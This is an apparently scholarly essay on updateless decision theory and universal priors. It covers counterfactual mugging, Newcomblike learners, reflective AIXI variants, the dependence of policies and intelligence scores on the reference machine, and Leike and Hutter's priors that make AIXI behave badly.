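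In the proof, the probability of h depended at most on the actions inside h. When the world contains predictors or copies of the agent, it may also depend on what π prescribes after histories that cannot occur together with h. If the agent changes its act after h, the term for h changes as before, but the terms for those other histories may change too, and an updating agent at h ignores them.

In counterfactual mugging, let x be 1 if the policy pays after heads and 0 if it refuses. With the agent's starting $100 included, the prior value is

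V = 1/2 · (100 − 100x) + 1/2 · (100 + 10,000x)

The first term is for heads and the second is for tails. The proof fails because the second term also depends on x, the agent's act after heads. Suppose we start with the policy that pays and change its act after heads to the one an updating agent prefers. The heads term rises by $50, and the proof implies that the total rises by the same amount. But the tails term falls by $5,000, so the total falls by $4,950.

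If we treat the reward as part of the percept, the history "tails, then $10,000" has probability x/2, and the history "tails, then nothing" has probability (1 − x)/2. We could ignore P(h) in the proof because no choice made after a different history affected it, but here the choice after heads determines which of the two tails histories can happen.

### Environments that respond to a policy

A predictor can be an ordinary person rather than an idealized being like Omega. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, give the example of a self-driving car that always drives cautiously. Other motorists learn its habits and cut it off more often than if it had been cautious only that day. In the standard reinforcement learning model, the next state and reward depend on the current state and action. Bell and colleagues let them also depend on the agent's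 policy, which is the probability that it would take each action.

They illustrate this with Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take an opaque box alone or take it together with a transparent box that holds a small sum. A predictor has filled the opaque box only if it expects the agent to leave the transparent one. In their version the opaque box holds 10 units or nothing, the transparent box holds 5, and the probability that the opaque box is full equals c, the probability with which the agent's policy takes one box. Taking one box is then worth 10c on average and taking both is worth 10c + 5. The value of the policy is

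c · 10c + (1 − c) · (10c + 5) = 5 + 5c

For any given policy, taking both boxes is worth 5 more than taking one. But the best policy always takes one box and has a value of 10.

Bell and colleagues studied learners that have no prior over worlds. Such a learner keeps a running estimate of how good each act is in each state and increasingly takes the act with the highest estimate. If its estimates become accurate and it settles on a policy, that policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every act it takes is the best available given that the agent follows that policy. In this version of Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy always takes both boxes, and it earns 5. In counterfactual mugging, paying after heads leaves the agent $100 worse off than refusing, whatever its policy, so such a learner can only settle on refusing.

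The best policy may also have to be random. In Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between two cities and dies if Death is in the same one. Death knows the agent's policy and goes to each city with the same probability as the agent. If survival is worth 10, a policy that picks Damascus with probability c is worth 20c(1 − c). Going to either city for certain is therefore worth 0, and tossing a fair coin is worth 5. Without predictors or memory failures, an agent never needs to randomise, because some deterministic policy is always optimal. Tossing the coin is also the only ratifiable policy here, so a learner that settles on a ratifiable policy can still end up with the best one. In simulations of an asymmetric version, where the best policy picks one city two thirds of the time, learners that gradually shifted toward the acts that looked better reliably found the best policy if they shifted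 slowly enough.

These learners struggle because they assign values to acts. Bell and colleagues contrast them with learners in earlier work that assigned values directly to policies and usually converged to the best policy they considered.

### Whether a universal class contains predictors

The effect of a predictor depends on how it accesses the policy. In Dai's format, the agent is a subroutine that Omega's prediction routine can call on any input. A world program is a finite text with a slot for the policy, so it has a length and a weight of 2^−ℓ(P) even if the policy that fills the slot is incomputable. Changing the policy in the slot changes what Omega's routine returns, which produces the x in the tails term.

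A program in Hutter's format receives only the actions the agent has taken, so a predictor must work out what the agent would have done. If the agent follows a computable policy, the environment program can contain the code of that policy, run it on the history in which Omega asks for money, and, if the coin lands tails, pay according to the result. AIXI's policy is incomputable, so no program can predict AIXI's action in every history. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) points out that, for the same reason, an environment that contains another AIXI agent falls outside the class of environments that AIXI considers.

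A single prediction needs much less, because Omega asks only one question and its prediction is one bit. One program pays after tails as though AIXI would pay if asked, and another withholds the money as though AIXI would refuse. Both are in the class, and one of them matches what AIXI would do. A program that stores answers to n yes-or-no questions needs roughly n extra bits, which divides its weight by about 2^n.

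However, a stored answer does not vary with the policy. When AIXI compares two policies, it considers how each program would respond to the actions of each policy, and the text of the programs stays the same throughout. Suppose that a fraction u of the weight is on the program that pays after tails. Leaving out the starting $100, the two policies are worth:

| Policy | Heads term | Tails term | Prior value |
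|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | −50 | 5,000u | 5,000u − 50 |
| Refuse | 0 | 5,000u | 5,000u |

Refusing is better by $50 for every value of u. If the agent would refuse, the program that withholds the money has predicted this correctly, but AIXI still uses that program with the same prediction when it evaluates the policy that pays. The same happens with a program that contains the code of a computable policy, because that code does not change when the agent considers a different policy. Hutter's class can therefore contain an environment whose predictions about the agent are all correct, and the equivalence proof still holds in it. With this prior, an updateless agent and an updating agent would both refuse.

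Repeated play can change AIXI's answer. Omega may judge the agent by its past payments, which are actions, so the program receives them. Paying can then bring later rewards, which AIXI can take into account. Nesov ruled out such rewards by stipulating that the agent's decision changes nothing else in reality.

Dai's format allows the prediction to vary, but it doesn't specify which parts of a world program vary with the policy. A program may contain a separately written copy of the agent's algorithm instead of a call to it. If the copy counts as the agent, the tails term contains x; otherwise it is constant. Dai left recognising such copies to his unspecified "mathematical intuition", so two agents with the same weights on the same programs could choose different policies because they recognise different copies.

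There may also be no best policy. For example, a world program might check the agent's answers to a numbered series of requests, in order, until it finds a refusal. If the first refusal is at number n, the program yields utility 1 − 1/(n + 1). If the agent never refuses, the search never ends and the utility is 0. Every policy that refuses at some point does worse than one that first refuses later, and the policy that never refuses does worst of all. A best policy does exist if every world program halts whatever the policy, utilities are bounded and the agent has finitely many acts to choose from. Each program then consults the policy on only finitely many inputs, so the prior value varies continuously with the policy and reaches a maximum. Similarly, Bell and colleagues show that a best policy always exists in their environments if transitions and rewards depend continuously on the policy,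 but may not exist otherwise.

### Treating acts as evidence

An agent can connect its choice with a prediction by treating the choice as evidence about what the predictor did. Everitt and colleagues worked this out for agents that act repeatedly. In their model a hidden state, such as whether the opaque box is full, influences both the agent's acts and its percepts. The agent starts with one given distribution over hidden states, acts and percepts, which they assume to be accurate. Their prior is therefore a model of one problem, with no universal mixture. They define three theories, which differ in what the agent conditions on when it weighs the hidden states after a history h:

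| Theory | The agent conditions on | Newcomb's problem | Newcomb, with a chance to look in the opaque box first | Sequential toxoplasmosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-evidential | h and the next act | One box | Doesn't look, takes one box | Sees the doctor, doesn't pet |
| Policy-evidential | h and all its planned future acts | One box | Doesn't look, takes one box | Skips the doctor, doesn't pet |
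| Causal | h only | Both boxes | Doesn't care about looking, takes both | Sees the doctor, pets |

The toxoplasmosis problem concerns a parasite that makes its hosts fond of cats. Petting a kitten is pleasant and is evidence of infection, but doesn't cause it. In the sequential version, the agent can first pay a doctor to find and remove the parasite, and may meet a kitten later. A policy-evidential agent plans not to pet the kitten, takes this plan as evidence that it is healthy, and saves the doctor's fee. An action-evidential agent treats only the act it is about to take as evidence, so it doesn't yet have this reassurance and goes to the doctor. Everitt and colleagues think the best choice is to see the doctor and pet the kitten, as the causal agent does, but the causal agent loses in Newcomb's problem.

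There is only one causal theory because intervening on all future acts gives the same prediction of the next percept as intervening on the next act alone. But its recommendations depend on how the modeller divides up the uncertainty. If the modeller merges all the hidden states into one, without changing the probabilities of any acts or percepts, the causal agent chooses like the action-evidential one. Everitt and colleagues say that a general rule for deciding what belongs in the hidden state is an open question. No prior over sequences of acts and percepts would supply that rule, because the original and merged models give every such sequence the same probability.

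The policy-evidential theory evaluates policies, but it isn't updateless, because it conditions on the history so far and requires the act after each history to be the best one given that history. Once the coin has landed heads and Omega has asked for the money, agents following any of the three theories refuse. The same requirement explains why both evidential agents avoid looking into the opaque box, since either would take both boxes once it saw the contents. The policy-evidential agent treats this plan as evidence that the opaque box is empty. The action-evidential agent doesn't, but if choosing to look isn't evidence about the contents, it assigns only the prior probability to finding the box full. If it doesn't look, it can take one box and treat that act as evidence that the box is full. An updateless agent has no reason to avoid looking if the predictor responds to its policy, because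 it can adopt the policy of taking one box even when it sees that the box is full, and the predictor will then fill it.

### Giving the environment access to the agent

These theories start from a given model. To use a universal prior instead, we would need a class of worlds that includes the agent, and AIXI's class does not. Adding AIXI's policy to the class doesn't help, because the enlarged class has a different mixture, and the best policy for that mixture may again be missing from the class. Meulemans and colleagues describe the same regress for two agents who try to include each other's policies. Each agent's prior needs to give positive weight to the world the agent is actually in, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth.

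Reflective oracles stop the regress. An oracle is an imaginary device that programs can consult for answers no ordinary program could compute. A reflective oracle answers whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than p, even if that program consults the same oracle. A program might ask whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no, so either fixed answer would be wrong. The oracle avoids this contradiction because it may answer at random, but only when the probability is exactly p. If it answers yes or no with equal probability, the program outputs 1 with probability 1/2, so the random answer is allowed.

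Meulemans and colleagues credit Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015) with proving that such oracles exist. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) then showed that some of them are limit computable, meaning a procedure's guesses eventually settle on the oracle's answers, although no one can tell when they have settled. They used these oracles to define a version of AIXI with a universal prior over environments that may consult the oracle, including environments that contain other agents of the same kind. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call the approach excellent and perhaps underappreciated, because the agent can be approximated by a procedure that improves the longer it runs. They add that it still describes an agent with unlimited computing power.

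Reflective AIXI chooses acts from an updated prior, as AIXI does. Its class contains environments that predict it correctly, but when it considers a different act, it holds fixed the environment programs and the predictions they have already made. The tails term in counterfactual mugging therefore still doesn't contain x. Such an agent would also defect against an exact copy of itself in a single prisoner's dilemma. In the version that Meulemans and colleagues use, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. If the agent holds the other player's move fixed, defecting always gains it exactly 1.

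### Agents that predict their own actions

An agent can also form beliefs about its own actions. Joint AIXI, which Wyeth and Hutter analyse, uses a single universal mixture over sequences of actions and percepts, so each hypothesis must predict what the agent does as well as what it sees. When the agent acts, it shifts weight toward the hypotheses that predicted that act, which makes it a kind of action-evidential agent. It chooses one act at a time, using an updated universal prior.

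Joint AIXI may fail to learn a trivial environment in which each percept copies the preceding action. AIXI's own mixture can learn it, because dominance keeps the probability of the correct percepts from falling below the copying environment's weight. Wyeth and Hutter prove that the joint mixture has no such lower bound, since for some action sequences the probability it gives to the whole run of correct percepts falls to zero.

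These sequences are incomputable, and the proof picks them to be as unhelpful as possible. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever produce one. Its policy lies outside its own class of hypotheses, so the usual convergence theorems don't rule this out. Rescaling the weights as Solomonoff did solves the problem for every deterministic environment, because the probability of the correct percept then approaches 1 whatever the agent does. The failure therefore comes from the weight that a semimeasure loses. Without rescaling, the probability of the wrong percept still becomes negligible relative to that of the right one, but the joint mixture keeps giving noticeable probability to the sequence stopping. Whether rescaling also helps in environments that involve chance is an open question.

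Self-AIXI, introduced by Catt and colleagues in 2023, has one mixture over environments and a separate mixture over policies that it might be following. Meulemans and colleagues explain that it uses the second mixture to predict its later acts, then chooses the act that is best if those predictions hold. Because the two sets of weights are separate, the agent learns nothing about its environment from its own acts. The framework leaves the choice of prior open, and under additional assumptions the agent's behaviour converges to AIXI's.

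Meulemans and colleagues combine these weights into one prior over "universes", each describing an agent and its environment together. Suppose that an agent in the prisoner's dilemma gives weight m to universes in which the other player is a copy that makes the same move, and 1 − m to universes in which the other player tosses a fair coin. Suppose also that both kinds of universe predict the agent's own move equally well. The expected payoff is 2m + (1 − m) = 1 + m for cooperating and m + 2(1 − m) = 2 − m for defecting, so the agent cooperates if m is above one half. An updateless agent with the same weights would get the same expected payoffs, since its policy also determines the copy's move. The two approaches agree here because both players face the same situation and the agent has not yet observed anything that rules out a branch.

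A universal prior favours environments that contain copies of the agent, without any explicit assumption about copies. Suppose a policy takes 100 bits to describe, and an environment that contains another agent with this policy takes 150. Describing them separately takes 250 bits, but a program that reuses the policy may need little more than 150, which raises the weight of the universe containing both by a factor of nearly 2^100. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under the Solomonoff prior, the agent's policy and its environment always carry some information about each other.

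Either reflective oracles or a newer construction, the reflective universal inductor, can ensure that the agent's own universe is in the class. The inductor, which has been proved to exist, is a universal mixture over programs that can query the predictions of that same mixture. Unlike a reflective oracle, it doesn't assign arbitrary outputs to programs that never finish computing, but it requires all the agents to share one prior and to plan only a limited number of steps ahead before relying on predictions of their own behaviour. In both constructions, the agent's predictions converge to the truth along the history that actually occurs. Its beliefs about acts it never takes may remain wrong, so even an agent that correctly predicts what it sees may be mistaken about what would have happened had it cooperated.

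The embedded agent of Meulemans and colleagues still refuses in a single counterfactual mugging. After heads, it gives no weight to universes in which the coin landed tails. Letting it choose a whole policy before the toss would not be enough to change this. Their formula for the probability of a history under a policy π is

ρ^π(h) = Π_t π(a_t | history before t) · ρ(e_t | history before t, a_t)

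where ρ is the mixture over universes. The formula replaces the agent's predicted actions with those of π but takes the percepts from ρ. The probability of receiving $10,000 after tails depends on the actions taken on the tails branch and on nothing that π prescribes after heads. Making it depend on x would require conditioning the percepts on the whole policy, including its answers on branches that did not occur. Meulemans and colleagues set aside theories that treat the whole policy as the thing chosen, because they are hard to formalise for repeated decisions, and Wyeth and Hutter leave updateless decision theory outside the scope of their paper.

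## How the choice of reference machine changes the chosen policy

An updateless agent that hears Omega's request still counts the world in which Omega would have rewarded it, with the weight the prior gave that world. Under a universal prior, this weight depends on the length of a program, which depends on the machine that runs it. Changing the machine changes the length by at most a constant. This is the usual defence against the dependence on the machine, and it is fairly good for prediction but weak for ranking policies.

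### Why prediction tolerates the constant

Take two universal machines, and write K₁ and K₂ for Kolmogorov complexity measured on each. Because machine 1 is universal, some string of bits makes it imitate machine 2 on everything that follows. Let c be the length of the shortest such string, which is the compiler constant for running machine 2's programs on machine 1. The invariance theorem is that, for every string x,

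K₁(x) ≤ K₂(x) + c

We can prove this by putting the imitation string in front of machine 2's shortest program for x. The combined program prints x on machine 1, so machine 1's shortest program for x can't be longer than the combined program. The same construction works for every program, so machine 1's prior gives each string at least 2^−c times the probability that machine 2's prior gives it. Swapping the machines gives another constant, c′, which may be much larger or smaller than c.

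Suppose that a 20-bit program on machine 2 generates an infinite string, and that c is 100. By the halving argument, a predictor that uses machine 2's prior makes at most 20 mistakes, and one that uses machine 1's prior makes at most 120. Over a million bits, the extra 100 mistakes hardly matter. If the source involves chance, c also appears under a square root in Hutter's bound. When an informed predictor expects to make 10,000 mistakes, going from 20 bits to 120 raises the limit on the universal predictor's excess mistakes from about 772 to about 1,990. As the run gets longer, the excess still shrinks toward zero as a share of its length.

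This tolerance depends on long runs, because a limit of 120 mistakes rules out nothing in the first 100 bits. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) adds that the constant distorts complexity most for short strings, such as those shorter than the program that implements the machine.

### A mugging decided by program lengths

In the original counterfactual mugging, the coin is fair because the problem stipulates it. Suppose instead that the world's program fixes how the coin lands. In world T, Omega takes $100 from an agent that pays when asked. In world R, Omega gives $10,000 to an agent that would have paid in T. Let l_T and l_R be the lengths of the programs for the two worlds. (If several programs produce a world, its length here means minus the base-2 logarithm of their total weight.) No other world depends on the agent's answer, so

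V(pay) − V(refuse) = 2^−l_R · 10,000 − 2^−l_T · 100

This is positive if and only if 2^(l_R − l_T) < 100, that is, if l_R − l_T is less than log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits. With whole-number lengths, the agent pays if R's program is at most 6 bits longer than T's and refuses otherwise.

Here are two machines on opposite sides of that line. The values include the agent's starting $100 and use R's weight as the unit:

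| | l_T | l_R | Weight of T relative to R | Value of paying | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | 300 | 304 | 16 | 10,100 | 1,700 |
| Machine 2 | 310 | 318 | 256 | 10,100 | 25,700 |

Machine 2 needs 10 more bits than machine 1 for T and 14 more for R. The 10 bits added to both programs reduce both weights by the same factor, so they don't affect the ranking. The extra 4 bits for R reverse the policy. Both priors are universal, and a compiler constant of 14 bits is enough to allow this change.

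An updating agent refuses on either machine, so in this problem the choice of machine matters only to the updateless agent. It would also matter little to a predictor that only had to guess whether Omega would ask for money, because the predictor would learn the answer once Omega acted and so make at most one mistake on either machine.

A larger reward makes the policy somewhat less sensitive to the choice of machine. If the reward is g times the payment, the agent pays only while R's program is less than log₂ g bits longer, so each extra bit requires the reward to double. If R's program is 100 bits longer, the reward must be more than 10^30 times the payment for the agent to pay.

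A genuinely random coin also helps prevent the reversal. If one program produces both outcomes by reading a random bit, each outcome adds one bit to the same program, so the two have equal weight. A compiler lengthens both by the same amount, so the agent pays as long as this program supplies most of the weight of both worlds. The reversal can happen only if the program's text determines the coin's result, for example by storing it.

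### The most that two constants guarantee

An elementary derivation shows what the invariance theorem does give an updateless agent. Suppose that all utilities are zero or more, and that for every world P

w₁(P) ≥ 2^−c · w₂(P) and w₂(P) ≥ 2^−c′ · w₁(P)

where w₁ and w₂ are the weights from the two machines. Let V₁ and V₂ be the prior values computed with those weights, and let π₁ and π₂ be the policies with the highest V₁ and V₂. Then

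V₂(π₁) ≥ 2^−c′ · V₁(π₁) ≥ 2^−c′ · V₁(π₂) ≥ 2^−(c+c′) · V₂(π₂)

The outer steps replace one machine's weights with the other's, which is valid because no utility is negative. The middle step holds because π₁ is the best policy under machine 1. So the best policy under one machine achieves at least 2^−(c+c′) times the best value under the other.

With two 10-bit constants, the guarantee is 2^−20, or about one millionth. No better bound holds in general. Suppose machine 1 gives world A a weight of 1/2 and world B a weight of 1/2,048, while machine 2 swaps these weights. One policy earns 1 unit in A and nothing in B, and another earns nothing in A and 1,023 units in B. Under machine 1, the first policy is worth 0.5 and the second slightly less, so the agent picks the first. Under machine 2, the first is worth 1/2,048 and the second 511.5, about a million times as much.

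The loss is smaller in many problems. In the mugging above, machine 1's policy of paying achieves 39% of the best value under machine 2. But this percentage depends on where the utility scale starts. If we count only gains and losses, without the starting $100, paying is worth −15,600 under machine 2 and refusing is worth 0. When utilities can be negative, the theorem doesn't guarantee any positive fraction of the best value.

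The same difficulty arises in using a universal prior to grade agents. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) describes a measure that scores an agent by its expected total reward in every computable environment, weighted by 2^−K. This score is the prior value of the agent's policy. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007), which proposed the measure, notes that changing the reference machine changes the weights only up to a multiplicative constant but can change the ranking of agents. It also reports that the ranking of some simple agents was not very sensitive to natural choices of machine. But *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that a suitable machine can make any agent's score depend almost entirely on one chosen environment. Leike and Hutter designed machines to make AIXI misbehave, and concluded that AIXI can have no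 invariance theorem.

### The search for a natural machine

These results would matter less if there were better reason to use one machine, or a small family of similar machines, as the reference. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* is the most systematic attempt to find such a machine or family. Müller begins with a string s of a million random bits, which an ordinary universal machine would print with probability about 2^−1,000,000. He then defines a second machine. If its input is a single 0, it prints s, and if its input starts with 1, it behaves like the ordinary machine on the remaining bits. This second machine is also universal, but it prints s with probability above one half.

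The second machine looks contrived, and Müller tried to make that impression precise. It can imitate the ordinary machine using one extra bit, but the ordinary machine needs all of s to imitate it. Unnatural machines may generally be the ones that are hard to imitate, so Müller imagined a random walk over universal machines. After a machine is fed one bit, the way it handles the remaining input defines a machine, which may differ from the original. The walk moves to this machine if it is universal, and picks the bit at random if both bits lead to universal machines. If the walk spent a stable long-run share of its time at each machine, those shares would form a stationary distribution, and we could use them as weights to average the machines' priors.

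The walk has no stationary distribution. Müller constructs an infinite chain of universal machines in which the walk moves from the first to the second with probability 1/2, from the second to the third with probability 3/4, then 7/8, and so on. The product of these probabilities is about 0.289, so a walk that starts at the first machine has at least that chance of never returning to it.

Some restricted sets of machines do have a stationary distribution. In Müller's example, each machine starts to imitate one fixed universal machine whenever a chosen string of bits appears in its input. Someone still has to choose the string and the fixed machine. Müller also proves that no restricted set can be uniquely natural. If we relabel the outputs of every machine in the set by a computable one-to-one rule, the new set also has a stationary distribution, with the same probabilities attached to the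 new labels.

Müller illustrates relabelling with a box of gas. We can record its state with the particles' positions first or their velocities first, and a computable rule translates one record into the other. The physics favours neither, yet the two records may differ in complexity. A relabelling could also exchange the records of T and R in the mugging. If R's program was 8 bits longer than T's before the exchange, it is 8 bits shorter afterwards, and an agent that would have refused now pays. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constant must fail, because things can always be renamed in this way. His theorems cover only his own construction. He argues for the wider conclusion but does not prove it, so someone could still defend one way of naming things on other grounds.

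#### Short compilers and small machines

We could instead pick a machine we trust and accept only machines with short compilers to and from it. Leike and Hutter object that this moves the arbitrary choice to the trusted machine. The requirement would also have to be very strict to help an updateless agent. If the compiler constants are c and c′, the difference l_R − l_T can change by up to c + c′ bits. An agent that pays because the difference is 4 bits on the trusted machine is guaranteed to pay on every accepted machine only if c + c′ is at most 2. Even a limit of 10 bits in each direction, which would be remarkably short for a compiler, is far too loose.

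*Universal Intelligence* suggests limiting the number of states and symbols in the reference machine, which excludes machines with a million random bits built in. But this measure of size presupposes a particular design of Turing machine, and other models of computation have other natural measures. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* describes earlier experiments that avoided picking one model by counting how often several models produced each string. For short strings, the counts from some of the models seemed to converge to a degree. This is mild evidence that simple models have something in common, but the strings were much shorter than the program for a world that contains an agent and its predictor.

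#### Symmetric machines

Legg and Veness needed a real reference machine for a test they could run, so they chose BF, a programming language with eight symbols in which every program is valid. They added a first bit that determines whether an environment's rewards change sign. Every environment then has a counterpart of the same length with the opposite rewards, so an agent that acts at random scores zero. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* (2021) proves more generally that if an agent scores s on a symmetric machine, then a second agent that acts as the first would if every reward had the opposite sign scores −s.

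Symmetry gives the scale a sensible zero, but it ties each environment's weight only to its twin's, so the weight of R relative to T can still be anything. In a single mugging, a symmetric prior may leave the agent no reason to choose one policy over the other. Suppose the prior contains only T, R and their twins, and Omega's request looks the same in T and in T's twin. A policy then loses in each world's twin whatever it gains in that world, so paying and refusing both have a prior value of zero. The program lengths matter again only if the agent can learn the sign of its rewards before it answers.

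#### The universe, the brain and the agent's language

Legg and Veness also say that a reference machine resembling the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists, and one resembling Prolog would favour environments with logical rules. They suggest that if we must use a complicated machine, it should resemble the real world, perhaps with three-dimensional space and elementary physics built in. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) takes the universe itself as the reference machine and measures a message's complexity by the volume of the smallest physical machine that can compute it.

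Using the agent's own brain or language as the reference machine is a similar choice. Its advantage is that the agent already uses it, so short descriptions in it are at least short for that agent. But two agents with different brains may then rank policies differently, even if they agree about every fact and want the same things. Languages also carry assumptions. A LessWrong commenter remarked that English favours explanations involving minds, while Turing machines favour worlds made of discrete cells over continuous fields such as those in Maxwell's equations.

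Basing the reference machine on our universe or our brains creates a special problem for an updateless agent, because we know what they are like only from observation. A predictor loses nothing by building its observations into the machine, since it would have conditioned on them anyway. But suppose the designer of an updateless agent waits until Omega has asked for the $100, then picks a machine that describes the observed world briefly. T's program becomes short, R's becomes relatively long, and the agent refuses to pay. The agent never updates its prior, but the prior already reflects the observation because the designer used it to choose the machine.

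### Whether complexity is objective

Solomonoff's prior is supposed to make Ockham's razor precise, but its definition depends on a free choice of universal machine. In *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Wei Dai asked what it means that we can't seem to define complexity without choosing such a machine, and whether complexity is therefore subjective. One commenter hoped to make it more objective by treating languages as points in a space, with the length of an interpreter as the distance between them. Another replied that this resembled finding the stationary distribution of a random walk and couldn't tell whether one would exist. Müller's theorem shows that none exists for the walk over all universal machines.

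Some writers welcome the freedom to choose the reference machine. According to *Ultimate Intelligence Part I*, Solomonoff found an objective universal machine but rejected it because it contained no prior information, which he thought a prior needs. *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence* suggests that sensitivity to the machine may be useful in a measure of intelligence, since a machine on which chess environments have short programs would give a measure of skill at chess. A tester can use several machines and report a separate score for each, but an agent that Omega has asked for money must either pay or refuse. To use several machines, the agent would have to combine them, and the weights would be as arbitrary as the choice of a single machine.

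Another response is to trust only conclusions that hold on every universal machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes this as standard practice in algorithmic information theory, where the theorems are true whichever machine we pick. It applies the same rule to the predictions of its own theory. The rule works well for statements about the long run, but it gives no recommendation in the mugging, because paying is best on some universal machines and refusing is best on others.

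The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg doubts that universal priors capture simplicity. In *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2016) rejects the argument that, because Solomonoff's predictor favours simple hypotheses and reliably finds the truth, a preference for simplicity leads to truth. He holds that the apparent measure of simplicity is better understood as an assumption of effectiveness, meaning roughly that a program could compute or approximate whatever produces the data. In a later chapter, Sterkenburg (2026) again criticises the claim that the approach provides a foundation for Ockham's razor, as well as the claim that it can serve as a theoretical ideal for developing machine learning methods.

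*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that defenders of the universal prior can't answer the charge of arbitrariness by appealing to long-run convergence and also answer the charge of uncomputability by appealing to computable approximations, because no computable approximation behaves like the universal prior in the limit. The convergence results help an updateless agent even less, since they presuppose updating. If Sterkenburg is right, the assumption behind a universal prior supports including every computable world but gives no reason to prefer one set of positive weights to another. The agent in the mugging needs such a reason, because its choice depends on whether T's weight is more than 100 times R's.

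## Universal priors under which the optimal agent behaves badly

In the mugging, changing the reference machine reversed a single decision, and only for an agent that never updates. Leike and Hutter showed that the choice of reference machine can determine everything AIXI does, even in environments that contain no predictor. Updating and updateless agents make the same choices in such environments, so the results apply to both. Rewards here lie between 0 and 1, and a policy's value is its expected discounted reward, scaled so that a policy earning 0.2 at every step has a value of 0.2.

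### The dogmatic prior

Pick any computable policy π, however foolish, and any universal mixture ξ. From these two, Leike and Hutter build an environment ν. As long as the agent does what π would do, ν produces percepts with the same probabilities as ξ. After the first action that π would not have taken, ν pays zero forever, an outcome they call hell. A program can compute π and can approximate ξ from below, so ν belongs to the class of environments that ξ averages over. The new prior is

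ξ′ = ½ · ν + (ε/2) · ξ

where ε is a small positive number. Every environment that had positive weight in ξ still has some in ξ′, so ξ′ is a universal mixture as well.

Suppose the agent has followed π so far and, judged by ξ, continuing with π is worth more than ε. Leike and Hutter prove that π's next action is then the only optimal one under ξ′. Take ε = 0.01. Because the agent has followed π, ν and ξ have given the same probability to everything it has seen, and no percept has shifted any weight between them. The posterior weight of ν is therefore

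½ / (½ + ε/2) = 1/(1 + ε) ≈ 0.990

at the first step and still 0.990 at the millionth. If the agent now departs from π, it gets nothing with probability 0.990. In the remaining case the most it could get is a reward of 1 forever, so departing is worth at most 0.0099. Continuing with π has the same value under ν as under ξ, which by assumption is more than 0.01. Following π is therefore better.

For example, let π always pull the left lever of a slot machine, where the left lever pays 0.2 on average and the right one 0.9. With experience, the agent's estimate of the left lever's average reward settles at 0.2, far above 0.01, so it keeps pulling that lever. A single reward from the right lever would reduce ν's weight to zero, because ν gives no reward after a departure from π. But the agent never pulls the right lever, because it departs from π only if it expects almost no reward from following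 it.

Leike's thesis extends the proof to classes of environments that do not contain the mixture itself. It pairs each environment with a modified copy that behaves identically while the agent follows π and gives no reward once the agent departs from π. With ε = 0.01, the new prior moves 99% of each environment's weight to its copy, which keeps the agent following π as before.

The same construction works in much simpler tasks. In sequence prediction, π might predict the right bit a third of the time, and AIXI with the matching prior would then do worse than random guessing, which is right half the time. In a Markov decision process, where the next percept depends only on the current one and the action, AIXI can stay forever in any loop that gives some reward. An agent that cares only about the next reward does learn to predict sequences, because once it can tell that π is about to predict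 the wrong bit, it expects almost no reward from following π and loses almost nothing by deviating.

Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can imitate any computable policy π to within any tolerance. With a discount factor of 0.9, for example, rewards after step 44 contribute less than 0.01 to a policy's value, on a scale from 0 to 1. There are finitely many histories up to that length, and ξ gives π a positive value after each, so some ε is smaller than all of these values. An AIXI whose dogmatic prior uses that ε copies π for 44 steps, so its value is within 0.01 of π's in every environment. The required ε may be far smaller than 0.01, because ξ may give π a value close to zero after some histories. If the agent has a finite lifetime, the imitation can be exact, and π need not be computable.

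### The indifference and Gödel priors

A different machine makes the agent indifferent between its actions. Suppose the agent has two actions, 0 and 1, and a lifetime of m steps. The new machine treats the first m bits of every program as a mask, with all masks equally likely. At each step where the mask has a 1, the machine flips the agent's action before passing it to the rest of the program, which runs as on the ordinary machine. For example, let m be 1, and let the ordinary prior give action 0 an expected reward of 0.9 and action 1 an expected reward of 0.2. The new prior puts half its weight on the mask that swaps the actions, so both have an expected reward of 0.55. For longer lifetimes, learning the early bits of the mask doesn't help the agent predict the next one, so it stays indifferent at every step.

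Under this indifference prior, every policy is optimal, and the agent's behaviour depends only on how it breaks ties. The result holds only for the lifetime of m steps the machine was built for. An agent that lived longer would have reason to learn what its actions do.

The Gödel prior, from Leike's thesis, targets AIXItl, Hutter's computable approximation to AIXI. AIXItl searches all proofs up to a fixed length in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. It keeps the short programs that provably never overestimate the value their policies will achieve. At each step it runs all of them for a limited time and takes the action of the program with the highest value estimate.

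Leike alters the reference machine so that, at step k, it first spends k steps searching Peano arithmetic for a contradiction. If the search ever succeeded, every program would report a value of 2, although the maximum is 1. A proof in Peano arithmetic that some program never overstates its value would therefore prove that the search never succeeds, and so that Peano arithmetic is consistent. Gödel showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this if it is consistent. In that case, AIXItl finds no program it can accept, however much time and however many proofs we allow it. The altered machine also gives the same output as the original on every input, so every weight stays the same and AIXI acts as before. AIXItl fails only because it needs proofs about the machine.

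### Scores and Pareto optimality

The universal intelligence measure, or Legg–Hutter intelligence, scores an agent by its policy's value under a universal prior, so AIXI gets the top score when it uses the same universal machine as the measure. If the machines differ, AIXI can score close to the minimum. The lowest-scoring agent plans as AIXI does but minimises reward. No program computes that agent exactly, but a program can store enough of its early actions that discounting makes the rest almost irrelevant. A dogmatic prior built on this stored policy makes AIXI score within any chosen margin of the minimum.

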